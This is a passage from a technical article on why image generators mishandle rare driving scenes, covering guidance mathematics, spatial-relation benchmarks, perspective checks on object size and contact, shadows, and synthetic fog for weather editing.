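A noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy picture falls fastest. The difference between the two predictions therefore corresponds to log *p*(text | image), the only term on the right that depends on both the image and the text. Multiplying that difference by *w* gives

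*p*(result) ∝ *p*(image) · *p*(text | image)^*w*

*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes guidance the same way. The last factor is high for pictures that unmistakably fit the caption, and raising it to a power widens the gap between these pictures and the rest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a training set holds equal numbers of storm posters and storm photographs. The caption "hurricane on a highway" has a likelihood of 0.9 given a poster and 0.3 given a photograph, because a real hurricane seen through a windscreen is mostly grey rain. At *w* = 1, posters make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the results. At *w* = 3, the likelihoods are cubed, and the posters' share rises to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.027), or about 96%.

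Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that this reading is only approximate. At every step, guidance adds noise and then reweights, which gives a different distribution from reweighting the images and then adding noise. In their simplest example, two classes of picture do not overlap, so every picture in a class fits its label equally well and reweighting should change nothing. Guidance still pushed the results to the edge of the class farthest from the other one, towards extremes that the researchers call "archetypes". If the classes were calm and stormy skies, guidance would produce the stormiest sky available, even without posters. The researchers also proved that when the network's predictions contain any error, a large enough *w* can carry the result outside the range of real images.

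*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives two effects of guidance from a simplified model. First, guidance magnifies whatever distinguishes each kind of picture from the average. If the pictures that match a caption form two clusters at −3 and +3 on some scale, and the overall average is 0, then guidance with *w* = 3 moves the clusters to roughly −9 and +9. Second, guidance crowds the results around a single picture, the one the program would produce if it started from zeros instead of random noise. The crowding has a limit, so some variety survives. The researchers also found both effects in large pretrained image models.

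Guidance could therefore account for both the cartoonish tornado and the repeated cherry blossom. Nobody can check this on DALL-E 2's pictures, because OpenAI did not let users change *w*. It would be easy to test on an open model by generating images from the same hurricane prompts at several values of *w* and counting how many look like posters. Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers of non-diffusion generative models have reported gains from similar guidance terms, so an autoregressive generator may show the same exaggeration.

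### When the rare element disappears

Generators also fail in the opposite way, by leaving out the unusual part of the prompt and returning a common scene. In April 2026, the blogger Christian Wittmann wanted a picture of a self-driving car taking a driving lesson. The prompt described a moving Volkswagen Golf with an instructor in the passenger seat and nobody in the driver's seat. Wittmann (2026) recounts in *The Self-Driving Car No AI Could Imagine* that ChatGPT failed repeatedly, even after a language model had rewritten the prompt as a precise scene description. Wittmann then tried the final prompt once each in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All three rendered the harbour and the lettering on the car well but put a person in the driver's seat.

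Wittmann blames a lack of training photographs of moving cars with an empty driver's seat. But generating the car with nobody inside was "no trouble", and adding the instructor afterwards with editing software produced the desired picture. The hard part was apparently combining an occupied passenger seat with an empty driver's seat. This evidence is anecdotal, with one picture per generator, and gives no failure rate. A similar difficulty with combinations may explain why Neece and colleagues' construction images showed the wrong accidents.

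*RADIANCE* (2026), a paper on unusual combinations, calls this "prior dominance", meaning that the common form of an object suppresses the rare attribute even when the generator can draw each separately. The approximate formula for guidance shows how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the training data holds 1,000 pictures of a car with a driver and a passenger for every one with only a passenger, and that the caption fits the rare picture twice as well. At *w* = 1, the rare picture makes up 2 in 1,002 results, or 0.2%. At *w* = 7, its twofold advantage grows to 2⁷ = 128, but its share is still only 11%. If the word "empty" hardly affects the text encoder's output, the caption fits both pictures equally well and no value of *w* helps.

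The same formula gives fantasy or cliché depending on the alternative images. The model produces a tornado poster rather than a tornado photograph because the poster fits the caption better. It keeps the driver in the car because a picture with a driver fits almost every word of the prompt and is far more common than one without.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, looked for when the rare attribute gets lost. They plotted attention, the weights that determine how much each word affects each part of the picture. Attention for a common attribute, as in "a brownish octopus", stayed on the animal throughout, while attention for a rare one spread out and weakened sharply in the middle and late steps. These are visualised examples, not a measured rate, but they suggest that the rare word has some influence early on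 and then loses it.

In one experiment with coloured shapes, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues built a training set in which the rear shape was blue whenever it was a circle, and never otherwise. Prompts could not reliably separate the colour from the shape, much as a prompt for an empty seat could not separate a moving car from its driver. The researchers then tried steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values during generation, and this produced blue shapes other than circles at a moderate rate. The models could therefore draw combinations that prompts did not reliably produce, so part of the failure lies in the link between words and images. Steering has a practical drawback for rare driving scenes, because the researchers computed those numbers from example pictures of the combination they wanted.

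### What newer generators do with rare prompts

Newer models handle strange prompts much better than those of 2022, but they still do worse on them than on ordinary ones. RareBench, a common test, has 320 prompts in eight categories, according to *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025). A typical prompt asks for a familiar thing with an unfamiliar attribute, such as a hairy octopus. Jiang and colleagues had a language model score the results from 0 to 100. Averaged over the eight categories, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, scored 46, and version 3.5, from 2024, scored 79. But on a separate set of scene prompts, which are probably closer to road pictures, version 3.5 scored 64.5, barely above the 64.0 of the intermediate version, SDXL.

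*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on generators of 2025 and 2026. The researchers wrote 1,092 scenarios, each in three versions. One follows the real world, one changes a law of nature or society and describes what would be visible, and one changes the law but leaves the generator to infer the result. Two vision-language models scored the images from 0 to 1. In a separate test, the researchers had ten open models generate images of 113 pairs of things that rarely occur together, and of common pairs for comparison. The table shows scores from one of the judges, Qwen3-VL.

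| Generator | Real world | Changed, result described | Changed, result not described | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | – | – |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 | – | – |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
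| BAGEL (open) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| BAGEL-CoT (open) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

All 14 generators in the study scored lower on the changed worlds than on the real one. The last two columns are more informative for driving, because a hurricane over a motorway is rare but possible, whereas a changed law of nature makes a scene implausible. All ten open models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare pairs, which is a modest loss.

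The scoring also exaggerates the larger drops, because the researchers set a generator's scores for the two changed versions of a scenario to zero if it scored below 0.5 on the real-world version. This rule lowers weak models' scores more than strong ones'. Lei and colleagues also argue that better knowledge of the ordinary world can make a generator worse at changed scenes, because Qwen-Image beat some rivals on real scenes without a matching lead on changed ones. But the four closed models scored highest on both, and under the other judge, Gemini 3 Pro, FLUX.2-dev led Qwen-Image on both.

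Larger models may help, though the evidence is mixed. The companies behind the closed models do not publish enough to separate the effect of size from that of better data. When Sethi and colleagues enlarged their model from about 22 million to 306 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it did better on unfamiliar counts and positions but no better on unfamiliar sizes or rotations.

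Better training captions have not fully solved the problem either. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions written by a model. When Zhou and Hong (2024) built *DiffuSyn Bench*, a test made of pictures with deliberate errors, such as a medieval knight at a laptop, DALL-E 3 still failed on 28.1% of the prompts written by a single language model. The failure rate fell to 5.8% when several language models wrote and checked the prompts together. Part of that improvement came from screening out prompts for images the generator could not produce, such as a tree's shadow that faces the sun, which does not help a developer who needs one particular rare scene.

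Rewording a prompt without changing the request brings smaller gains. Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects and attributes with descriptions, which should make a model less likely to draw the usual image. In a driving prompt, "a tornado" would become "a dark column of dust reaching from the cloud to the ground". Scores on the changed worlds rose for all ten open models, but only by 0.01 to 0.09.

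A method called R2F uses a language model to find a common phrase with the same attribute, such as "a bearded person" for "a bearded apple", and uses both phrases while removing the noise. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score only from 74 to 75 and lowered its score for relations between objects from 72 to 63. They were promoting a rival method, but *ADAPT* (2026) also reports a weakness in R2F, which is that the pictures vary because the language model's answers vary.

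Jiang and colleagues got a larger gain by changing the guidance formula. They add a term that isolates the rare part of the prompt:

*e* = *e*(no text) + *w*[*e*(rare) − *e*(no text)] + *s*[*e*(rare) − *e*(common)]

For a flooded motorway, the rare prompt would be "a flooded motorway" and the common one "a motorway", so the last bracket contains roughly the effect of the flood. The strength *s* controls how much the program amplifies that effect. Adding this term and an outline from a reference picture raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's RareBench score from 79 to 88 without further training. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) also reports that existing models improved in every RareBench category. These gains support the idea that generators can draw more rare combinations than ordinary prompts bring out. But amplification also distorts the object. When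 the researchers set *s* to 9, the octopus lost its shape, and even at moderate settings they needed the outline to preserve it.

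## Why objects get the wrong place, size or contact

An image generator can draw a convincing moose but put it in the wrong lane, make it taller than a bus or leave it floating above the road. Some of these errors occur because generators easily miss phrases such as "to the left of" in a caption. Others would remain even if the generator interpreted every caption perfectly, because its training does not explicitly require images to follow the geometry of a camera, as real photographs do.

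### How words become positions

Many diffusion models divide the noisy picture into small patches and connect them to the words of the caption through a calculation called cross-attention. The text encoder supplies an embedding for each word. Each patch then takes in information from all the words, but mostly from those that match it best:

weight of word *j* for patch *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

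Here *q*ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers that the network computes from the patch's content and location, and *k*ⱼ is a list of the same length that it computes from the word. The product *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ is large when the two lists point in the same direction. If "van" and "cyclist" are the only words, and their scaled products are 2 and 0, the patch takes 88% of its information from "van".

A spatial relation is harder to convey than an object, because "left of" doesn't describe what any patch of an image looks like. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) studied how diffusion models generate spatial relations by training small models from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle".

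One version of the model received the words without their order. It could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square" or "blue square above red circle", because all three contain the same words. Those words fit four different pictures. The model drew the right two shapes in 86% of its pictures, gave them the right colours in 42%, and also arranged them correctly in 21%. These results are close to the 43% and 21.5% expected from choosing at random among the four pictures whenever the shapes were right. With word order restored, the figures rose to 86% for colours and 84% for arrangement. The same mix-up can occur in road scenes, since "a white van behind a red lorry" shares its words with "a red lorry behind a white van" and "a red van behind a white lorry".

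In the version with word order, the researchers found an attention head, a part of the network with its own set of weights, that turned relation words into positions in the picture. For "above", it gave the highest weights to patches at the top, and the weights decreased towards the bottom. It did this at the first step, when the picture was still pure noise. A few steps later, a second head drew the named shape in the area the first had marked. When the researchers disabled the first head's attention to the relation words, the share of correct arrangements fell from 67% to 33%.

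The models behaved differently with T5, a pretrained text encoder that many open generators use. T5 mixes the meaning of the whole sentence into each word's embedding, and the diffusion model learned to get the relation mainly from the name of the second shape. Masking the relation word had little effect, but adding "the" before the second shape's name, where the training captions never had it, cut correct arrangements from 81% to 50%. The pictures still showed the right shapes in the right colours, but often in the wrong places.

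These are toy models, whereas a commercial generator has been trained on many millions of instances of the word "the". When Wang, Fan and Pan applied the same analysis to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained open generator, they again found a few heads strongly associated with placement. But PixArt-Sigma was poor at the task, doing noticeably better than nothing on only 8 of 30 object pairs. The mechanism is therefore plausible for generators of this type, but it has not been tested in closed ones. DALL-E 2 probably had even less information about placement, because it compressed the caption into a single CLIP embedding. Earlier researchers have argued that such an embedding cannot represent spatial relations and other properties of an image at the same time.

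### Scores on spatial prompts

Image generators have become much better at depicting simple relations between objects. GenEval, a test from 2023, uses an object detector to check pictures generated from 553 short prompts about everyday objects. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best overall score rose from 0.61 at the test's launch to about 0.90 for recent models. One of GenEval's six categories covers position, such as whether one object is to the right of another. In this category, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists scores of 0.22 for FLUX.1 dev (2024), 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024), 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 (2025) and 0.85 for the paper's own model.

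Scores drop when prompts go beyond two objects side by side. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduced a test that adds facing directions, 3D relations and more complex arrangements. GPT Image 1 scored 0.84 on GenEval overall but 0.37 on this test, and the open model Qwen-Image fell from 0.87 to 0.23. The new test also includes written text in the picture, which accounts for part of the drop and has little to do with object placement.

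In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested spatial skills separately. They wrote 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each with ten requirements, such as an object's position, the direction it faces and which object partly hides another. A vision-language model answered ten multiple-choice questions about each generated image without seeing the prompt. An answer counted only if the model gave it in at least four of five rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 23 generators.

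| Generator | All ten skills | Position | Facing direction | Relative size or number | Occlusion | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 28.5 | 19.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 42.0 |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 54.8 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT Image 1 (2025) | 60.5 | 53.3 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 80.9 |
| Nano Banana (2025) | 61.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 81.4 |
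| Seedream 4.0 (2025) | 62.7 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 32.1 | 33.8 | 83.0 |

The researchers note that the scores for relative size and occlusion are close to the 20% that random answers would earn. That comparison is a little misleading because the judge could also choose "none", so a generator can score below 20%, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The judge was also less reliable on these skills, with a balanced accuracy of 73% against human annotators, so some of the failures may be the judge's errors. A prompt with ten requirements is also harder than most driving prompts. Still, the best generators can draw a person in mid-stride but often get wrong which of two objects is in front, and this gap between motion and occlusion is too wide to blame on the judge alone.

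The researchers also credit better text encoders for part of the progress. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses only CLIP, came last. Models that use T5 scored in the mid-fifties, and Qwen-Image, which uses a language model as its encoder, scored 60.6. The newer models are also far larger and were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

Traffic descriptions can also be ambiguous, because "left" can mean the left of the picture or the left of a vehicle. If a bus faces the camera, a cyclist on the bus's left belongs on the right of the picture. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, one from the camera's view and the other from the view of an object in the scene. They scored 22 generators using object detection,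 depth estimation and a vision-language model, and the combined scores agreed with human annotators in 87% of cases. A picture passed only if the object was in the right place and the reference object faced the right way.

GPT-Image-2, from 2026, passed 68.2% of the camera-view prompts but only 38.2% of the object-centred ones. Seedream 5.0 did best on the object-centred prompts, at 44.3%. The generators did worst when the reference object's left and right were reversed in the picture, like those of the oncoming bus, with average accuracy across all 22 falling from 68.5% to 18.8%. In about three quarters of these pictures, they put the second object on the side of the picture that matched the word "left" or "right", regardless of which way the reference object faced. A developer would therefore do better to write "on the right side of the picture" than "on the bus's left".

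Hu and colleagues tested even newer generators on 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible. A picture earned a strict pass only if it met every demanding requirement. On spatial and 3D prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 passed 18.4% and Google's Nano Banana Pro 11.2%, compared with 1.3% for GPT Image 1. This category includes exercises such as three-point perspective and unfolded solids, so the figures don't measure how often generators fail on road pictures.

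When a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score over all nine categories rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its spatial score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, passed 26.7% of the spatial prompts, though its pictures were less attractive. Unlike an image generator, a program has to state where each object goes. Similarly, *SpatialGuard* (2026), which sets the positions, depth order and camera in a separate planning step before drawing, reports its largest gains in depth, support and scale.

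More training on spatial examples also helps. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that users often need several attempts to get a complex arrangement right. They trained a model on more than 80,000 pairs of better and worse pictures to score spatial accuracy, then used its scores as rewards in further training, with consistent gains. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three open generators on 15,400 pictures with corrected captions, which raised their overall scores by 4 to 6 points. One of them, UniWorld-V1, improved from 26.1 to 34.6 on relative size and from 26.8 to 31.6 on occlusion, but remained far from reliable on both.

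### The geometry of a road photograph

An object can be on the correct side but have the wrong size or point of contact with the road. In a photograph, the camera's perspective determines how these two are related.

A simple camera records a point at

*x* = *fX*/*Z* and *y* = *fY*/*Z*

where *X* is the point's sideways distance from the camera's axis, *Y* its vertical distance from that axis, *Z* its distance ahead and *f* the focal length in pixels. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) sets out these equations and observes that photographs have no choice but to follow them. Most training objectives for generators instead reward image quality and agreement with the prompt, and can neglect perspective, shadows and lighting. The training photographs do obey the equations, so a generator that imitated them perfectly would too. But a kerb that runs a few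 degrees off changes so few pixels that the objective barely penalises it.

Now take a level camera at height *h* above a flat road. The horizon appears at the height of the camera, where *y* is 0. An object of height *H* stands on the road at distance *Z*. Its base is *h* below the camera, so

base below the horizon = *fh*/*Z*

height in the picture = *fH*/*Z*

Dividing the second by the first gives

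height in the picture / base below the horizon = *H*/*h*

The focal length and the distance cancel. However far away the object stands, the ratio is the same.

If *f* = 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.5 m above the road, a 1.8 m tall person 20 m away is 90 pixels tall in the image, with their feet 75 pixels below the horizon. The ratio of the person's pixel height to the feet's distance below the horizon is 1.2, which equals 1.8/1.5. At 40 m, the two pixel measurements halve to 45 and 37.5, so the ratio is still 1.2. If a generator draws a figure 180 pixels tall with its feet 75 pixels below the horizon, the ratio is 2.4, so the figure is 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6 m tall.

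The same figure could also be a person of normal height who is floating. At 10 m, someone 1.8 m tall takes up 180 pixels, but their feet should be 150 pixels below the horizon. Feet only 75 pixels below it would be 0.75 m above the road. A viewer can't tell a giant at 20 m from a hovering pedestrian at 10 m by the outline alone, and has to use other evidence, above all the shadow where the feet should meet the ground.

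A generated picture has no real camera, so nobody knows *h*. Comparing two objects on the same road removes it:

*H*₁/*H*₂ = (height₁/base₁) / (height₂/base₂)

If the roof of a car in the same picture just touches the horizon, the car's ratio is 1, so the 180-pixel figure is 2.4 times as tall as the car. An ordinary pedestrian standing on that road could not appear that tall in a real photograph.

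The test has limits, and small departures from its assumptions matter:

- On a slope, the base of the object is not *h* below the camera. If the road 20 m ahead is half a metre higher than under the car, the person's feet are only 50 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives 2.7 m for someone 1.8 m tall.
- If the camera tilts, the horizon leaves the middle of the picture. A downward tilt of one degree moves it up by about 17 pixels. Anyone who still measures from the middle gets a height of about 2.35 m for the same person. Measuring from the true horizon almost removes this error when the tilt is small.
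- A traffic light, a bird or a leaping deer has no point of contact with the road, so the ratio says nothing about its size.

The horizon and the contact point are also hard to locate in practice. *PhyScale* (Li, Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a program that estimates both, works out where each object stands on the ground and compares its size with a table of typical dimensions. The program identified the object of the wrong size and estimated the correction to within 20% in 57% of cases for computer-rendered scenes with known geometry, and in 44% for photorealistic generated images.

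Perspective also constrains which way vehicles face. The edges of a straight lane are parallel, so in the picture they converge on one vanishing point. The sides of a car driving straight along the lane are parallel to those edges and must converge on the same point. If the car is turned by an angle θ, its sides converge *f* · tan θ pixels further along, which is 176 pixels for a turn of 10 degrees in the example above. This new point must also lie on the horizon if the road is flat, because *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) explains that the vanishing points of lines on parallel planes all lie on one line. A generator can therefore draw a car and a lane that each look fine alone but together imply two different cameras.

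### Wrong sizes and wrong lines in finished pictures

Generators often get relative sizes wrong even when the objects are familiar. *GenScale* (Li, Whitton and colleagues, 2026) used 400 prompts that each name two to four everyday objects, the largest 4 to 20 times the size of the smallest. Half of the prompts allowed the objects to be at different distances, and the other half required them to stand side by side. A vision-language model, calibrated against nine human raters, judged each pair of objects. A size counted as plausible if it was within about 20% of the true size, after allowing for distance and viewing angle.

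| Generator | Plausible, any distance | Plausible, side by side | Small too large or large too small, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 65.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 51.1% | 52.8% | 35.8% |
| FLUX.2 | 45.5% | 23.3% | 69.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36.7% | 24.5% | 70.0% |

Generators draw small things too large and large things too small, as if every object were drifting towards a typical size in the frame. If the same happens in traffic scenes, a lorry would more often be too small for the cyclist beside it than too large. This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues left out people, dogs and other things that vary a lot in size.

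Distance hides many of these errors. When the layout was free, the generators placed the smaller object closer to the camera in 79% of comparisons. A nearby small object may fill as much of the picture as a distant large one and still look reasonable. In an example from Li, Wu and Gong, their correction program made a cone 2.13 times as large and moved it 1.91 times as far away, so the cone grew by only 12% in the picture. The developer of a driving image usually cares about the distance, so moving an object can't compensate for its wrong size. If the prompt puts a lorry and a cyclist level with each other in adjacent lanes, the situation resembles the side-by-side column.

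Stating the dimensions helps. In another part of *GenScale*, the prompt gave a product's measurements and a reference photograph, and the generator had to show the product with a person or a body part. GPT-Image-2 got 79% of the sizes right, and its errors were mostly products drawn too large.

The evidence on perspective and shadows is older. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether geometry alone can reveal that an image is generated. Their outdoor photographs came from the street-scene collections Berkeley Deep Drive and Mapillary Vistas. They captioned the photographs with captioning models, then used four 2023 generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, to produce images from those captions. To rule out clues in texture or colour, they first trained a classifier on the pixels and kept only the images on which it failed.

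They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines, and the third an estimate of how each part of the image relates to the horizon and vertical direction. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph, so guessing would score 0.5. On outdoor images where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the perspective classifier scored 0.84. Maps of the image regions that influenced the classifiers highlighted façades and road markings with distorted perspective, and pedestrians on opposite sides of a street whose shadows ran in different directions. Classifiers trained on one generator's images also worked on images from most of the others, including DALL-E 3.

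This shows that the geometry of generated pictures differed from that of photographs, but not how many generated pictures contained an error that a person or a detector would pick up. A classifier can also rely on differences that are not errors, such as a tendency to generate symmetrical streets.

*ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows perspective errors in street scenes from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the parallel edges of buildings along a street are extended, the lines meet at several points instead of one. The paper describes the errors as small angles that have a large effect on the impression of depth. Its examples were selected, so they don't show how often the errors occur, and all three generators predate 2025. It is unclear whether the 2026 generators make these errors as often, but the poor results on *GenOlympiad*'s spatial prompts,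 which include perspective exercises, suggest that at least the hard cases remain.

### Contact, shadows and overlap

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) distinguishes several errors that people tend to group together as "floating". A floating object has a visible gap between itself and its support. Another object may touch the ground and cast a long shadow but lack a contact shadow, the narrow dark band where it meets the surface, so it appears to hover although its position is right. In other cases, the long shadow is missing or points the wrong way for the light on the object.

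In sunlight, an upright object of height *H* casts a shadow of length *H*/tan *a* on a flat road, where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. At 30 degrees, a person 1.8 m tall casts a 3.1 m shadow, and a lorry 3.6 m tall casts a 6.2 m shadow. These shadows are parallel on the road because the sun is so far away, but they may not look parallel in the image, where they converge on their own vanishing point. Headlights and street lamps are close, so shadows at night can correctly point in different directions.

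A generator has to get all this right without being given the sun's position. *VSDiffusion* (2026), a paper on adding shadows to composite images, calls the task ill-posed because the picture alone gives neither the exact lighting nor the shape of the scene, so several different shadows would look plausible for the same object. The difficulty is making every shadow in the frame consistent with the same sun. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that generators fail here because both shadows and perspective require details at opposite ends of a picture to agree precisely.

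Overlap must also agree with ground contact. On a flat road, an object whose base is lower in the picture is closer to the camera and must cover whatever lies behind it. In the earlier example, if an oncoming car's front bumper is 20 m away, its front tyres meet the road roughly 75 pixels below the horizon. A person crossing 2 m in front of the car is 100 pixels tall, with feet 83 pixels below the horizon, and their legs must hide part of the bumper. If the bumper hides the legs, or if the feet are only 70 pixels below the horizon while the body still covers the car, overlap and ground contact imply opposite depth orders.

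The phrase "in front of the car" is also ambiguous because it can be read from the car's point of view or the camera's. From the car's point of view, the space in front of an oncoming car is on the camera's side. If the car is driving ahead in the same lane, that space is on the far side, and the car should hide most of the person. Gu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 41% on prompts that put something in front of an object from that object's own point of view, against 63% when the prompt described the same place from the camera's point of view.

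Image generators can also get a vehicle's heading wrong. Even on the simplest camera-view prompts, GPT-Image-2 drew the reference object facing the wrong way in about one picture in five, and the average generator did so far more often. The test used only four directions for each camera view, so a car pointing 10 degrees across its lane would probably have passed. On a motorway, that angle would mean the driver is leaving the lane.

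When prompted for a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, image generators are good at rendering the walking pose, moderately good at making the person and the car face the right way, and poor at getting right which one covers the other.

### What generators represent internally

Generators do seem to contain some information about depth. Sarkar and colleagues cite several studies of the internal values of StyleGAN, an older type of generator, and of diffusion models. In those studies, researchers found that the values implicitly capture depth, the orientation of surfaces and which object supports another, although the models had trained only on flat pictures.

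A network can hold information about depth and still draw crooked streets and stray shadows, because that information may be too coarse. To put a lorry behind a cyclist, the network needs only the order of the two. To draw the lorry at the right size, it needs the ratio of their distances, and to make the lorry's edges converge with the lane, it needs the angle to within a degree or so. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the models cannot fully translate their internal geometry into accurate pictures. They speculated that more data would not be enough and that generators would need a different structure. GPT-Image models' scores on *GenOlympiad*'s spatial prompts rose from 1.3% to 18.4%, which shows that performance can improve considerably. OpenAI has not published the designs, so it is unclear whether data or structure was responsible.

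Video generators struggle to keep objects present and their shapes consistent as the camera moves through a driving scene. *LSD-3D*, by Ost, Ramazzina and colleagues, attributes this to the lack of an explicit 3D scene. Its method builds the geometry first and then adds the surfaces, which is one of several ways to guide a generator with 3D information.

### Rare scenes and ordinary ones

Most of the errors in size, perspective and shadow also occur in images of common subjects. *GenScale* used common objects, the captions in the shadow study described ordinary rooms and streets, and the crooked vanishing lines appeared on ordinary buildings. A developer who generates only sunny city traffic will see these errors too.

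Errors of arrangement are likely to be more common in rare scenes, because a generator that fails to follow a spatial relation in the prompt falls back on the usual one. Wang, Hu and colleagues note that generators tend towards default poses, such as a front view. In common traffic the default is often right, so the mistake doesn't show. A car driving the wrong way up a motorway is unusual only in its heading, so giving it the default heading turns it into normal traffic. Rare scenes also tend to need longer descriptions. In tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 succeeded in 50.9% of pictures when the prompt gave one relation from an object's own point of view, and in 12.8% when it chained two such relations.

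Size errors may also get worse with rarity. Sethi and colleagues' small models failed on circles outside the familiar range of sizes, and the drift towards a typical size in *GenScale* would make an unusually large animal too small. Nobody seems to have tested this on road scenes. A simple experiment would be to generate the same street with a dog, a cow and a moose at the same spot, in clear weather and in fog, and compare each animal's height with the distance from its feet to the horizon. The spatial anomalies in WEDGE can't replace such a test because they weren't counted.

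Bad weather also makes the errors harder to find. Dense fog hides the horizon and the far end of the lane markings, snow covers the kerb, and thick cloud leaves no long shadows to compare. Standing water can hide the point where a tyre meets the road, and it adds a reflection that has to match the vehicle. A car of the wrong size or in the wrong place may therefore pass inspection.

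## Changing the weather in a real photograph

The objects in a real clear-day photograph already have the right size, position and heading, and they keep them as long as an image-editing model changes only colours and textures within the existing outlines. If nothing has moved, existing labels, such as boxes around cars or marked lanes, still fit the edited picture, which can save labelling work.

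Some editing models change the photograph so much that they damage objects in the scene, while others leave signs of the original weather.

### Typical errors

The most dangerous error for driving data is a changed or missing road user. In *WeatherEdit*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the editor TurboEdit turned pedestrians in street scenes into water reflections and, in a foggy scene, into trees. In *IntrinsicWeather*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen-Image-Edit and WeatherWeaver changed the number and poses of pedestrians when asked to remove dense mist, and altered the scene's geometry and a car's colour when asked to remove snow. Removing weather is harder than adding it in one respect, because the model has to guess what the fog or snow was hiding.

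Editors that change too little often add the weather without its effects on the scene. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, FLUX.1 Kontext, a general editor from 2025, added rain streaks to a sunny street but left the sharp shadows on the ground. Rain may also fall on a dry road, or snow may fill the air without settling on anything. Shadows from the sun look even more out of place when an editor darkens the picture to turn day into night.

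General image editors can reproduce some real lighting changes. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, with a light source on in one and off in the other, and compared the real change with the editors' versions. The best models were remarkably consistent with the real lighting, though all of them made more errors in areas that received little light. Removing the sun from a street scene is a different task, and *PICABench* (2025) lists missing or misaligned shadows and "floating" reflections among the typical failures of image editors.

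A common way of checking edits can hide the second kind of error. Researchers often measure semantic preservation by comparing the picture's structure before and after the edit, so an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, FLUX.1 Kontext had the highest structural similarity, at 85.5 against 73.6 for their own method, but failed to add or remove weather effectively. Qian and colleagues similarly found that an older method scored best on content preservation but produced barely visible snow. A preservation score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the weather changed.

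### How fog depends on distance

Fog is the easiest weather to add because a short formula describes its main effect:

*I* = *J* · exp(−*bd*) + *A* · [1 − exp(−*bd*)]

*J* is the brightness of a point in the clear photograph, and *I* is its brightness in fog. *A* is the brightness of the fog, which comes from light that the droplets scatter towards the camera. *d* is the distance from the camera to the point, in metres, and *b* sets the density of the fog, per metre. The factor exp(−*bd*) is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera through the fog.

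*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) relates *b* to visibility, the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through. This distance is −ln(0.05)/*b*, or about 3/*b*. Since fog officially means visibility below 1 km, *b* must be at least 0.003 per metre. A value of 0.03 gives visibility of about 100 m.

Take *b* = 0.03, a dark car with *J* = 0.2 and fog with *A* = 0.8, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

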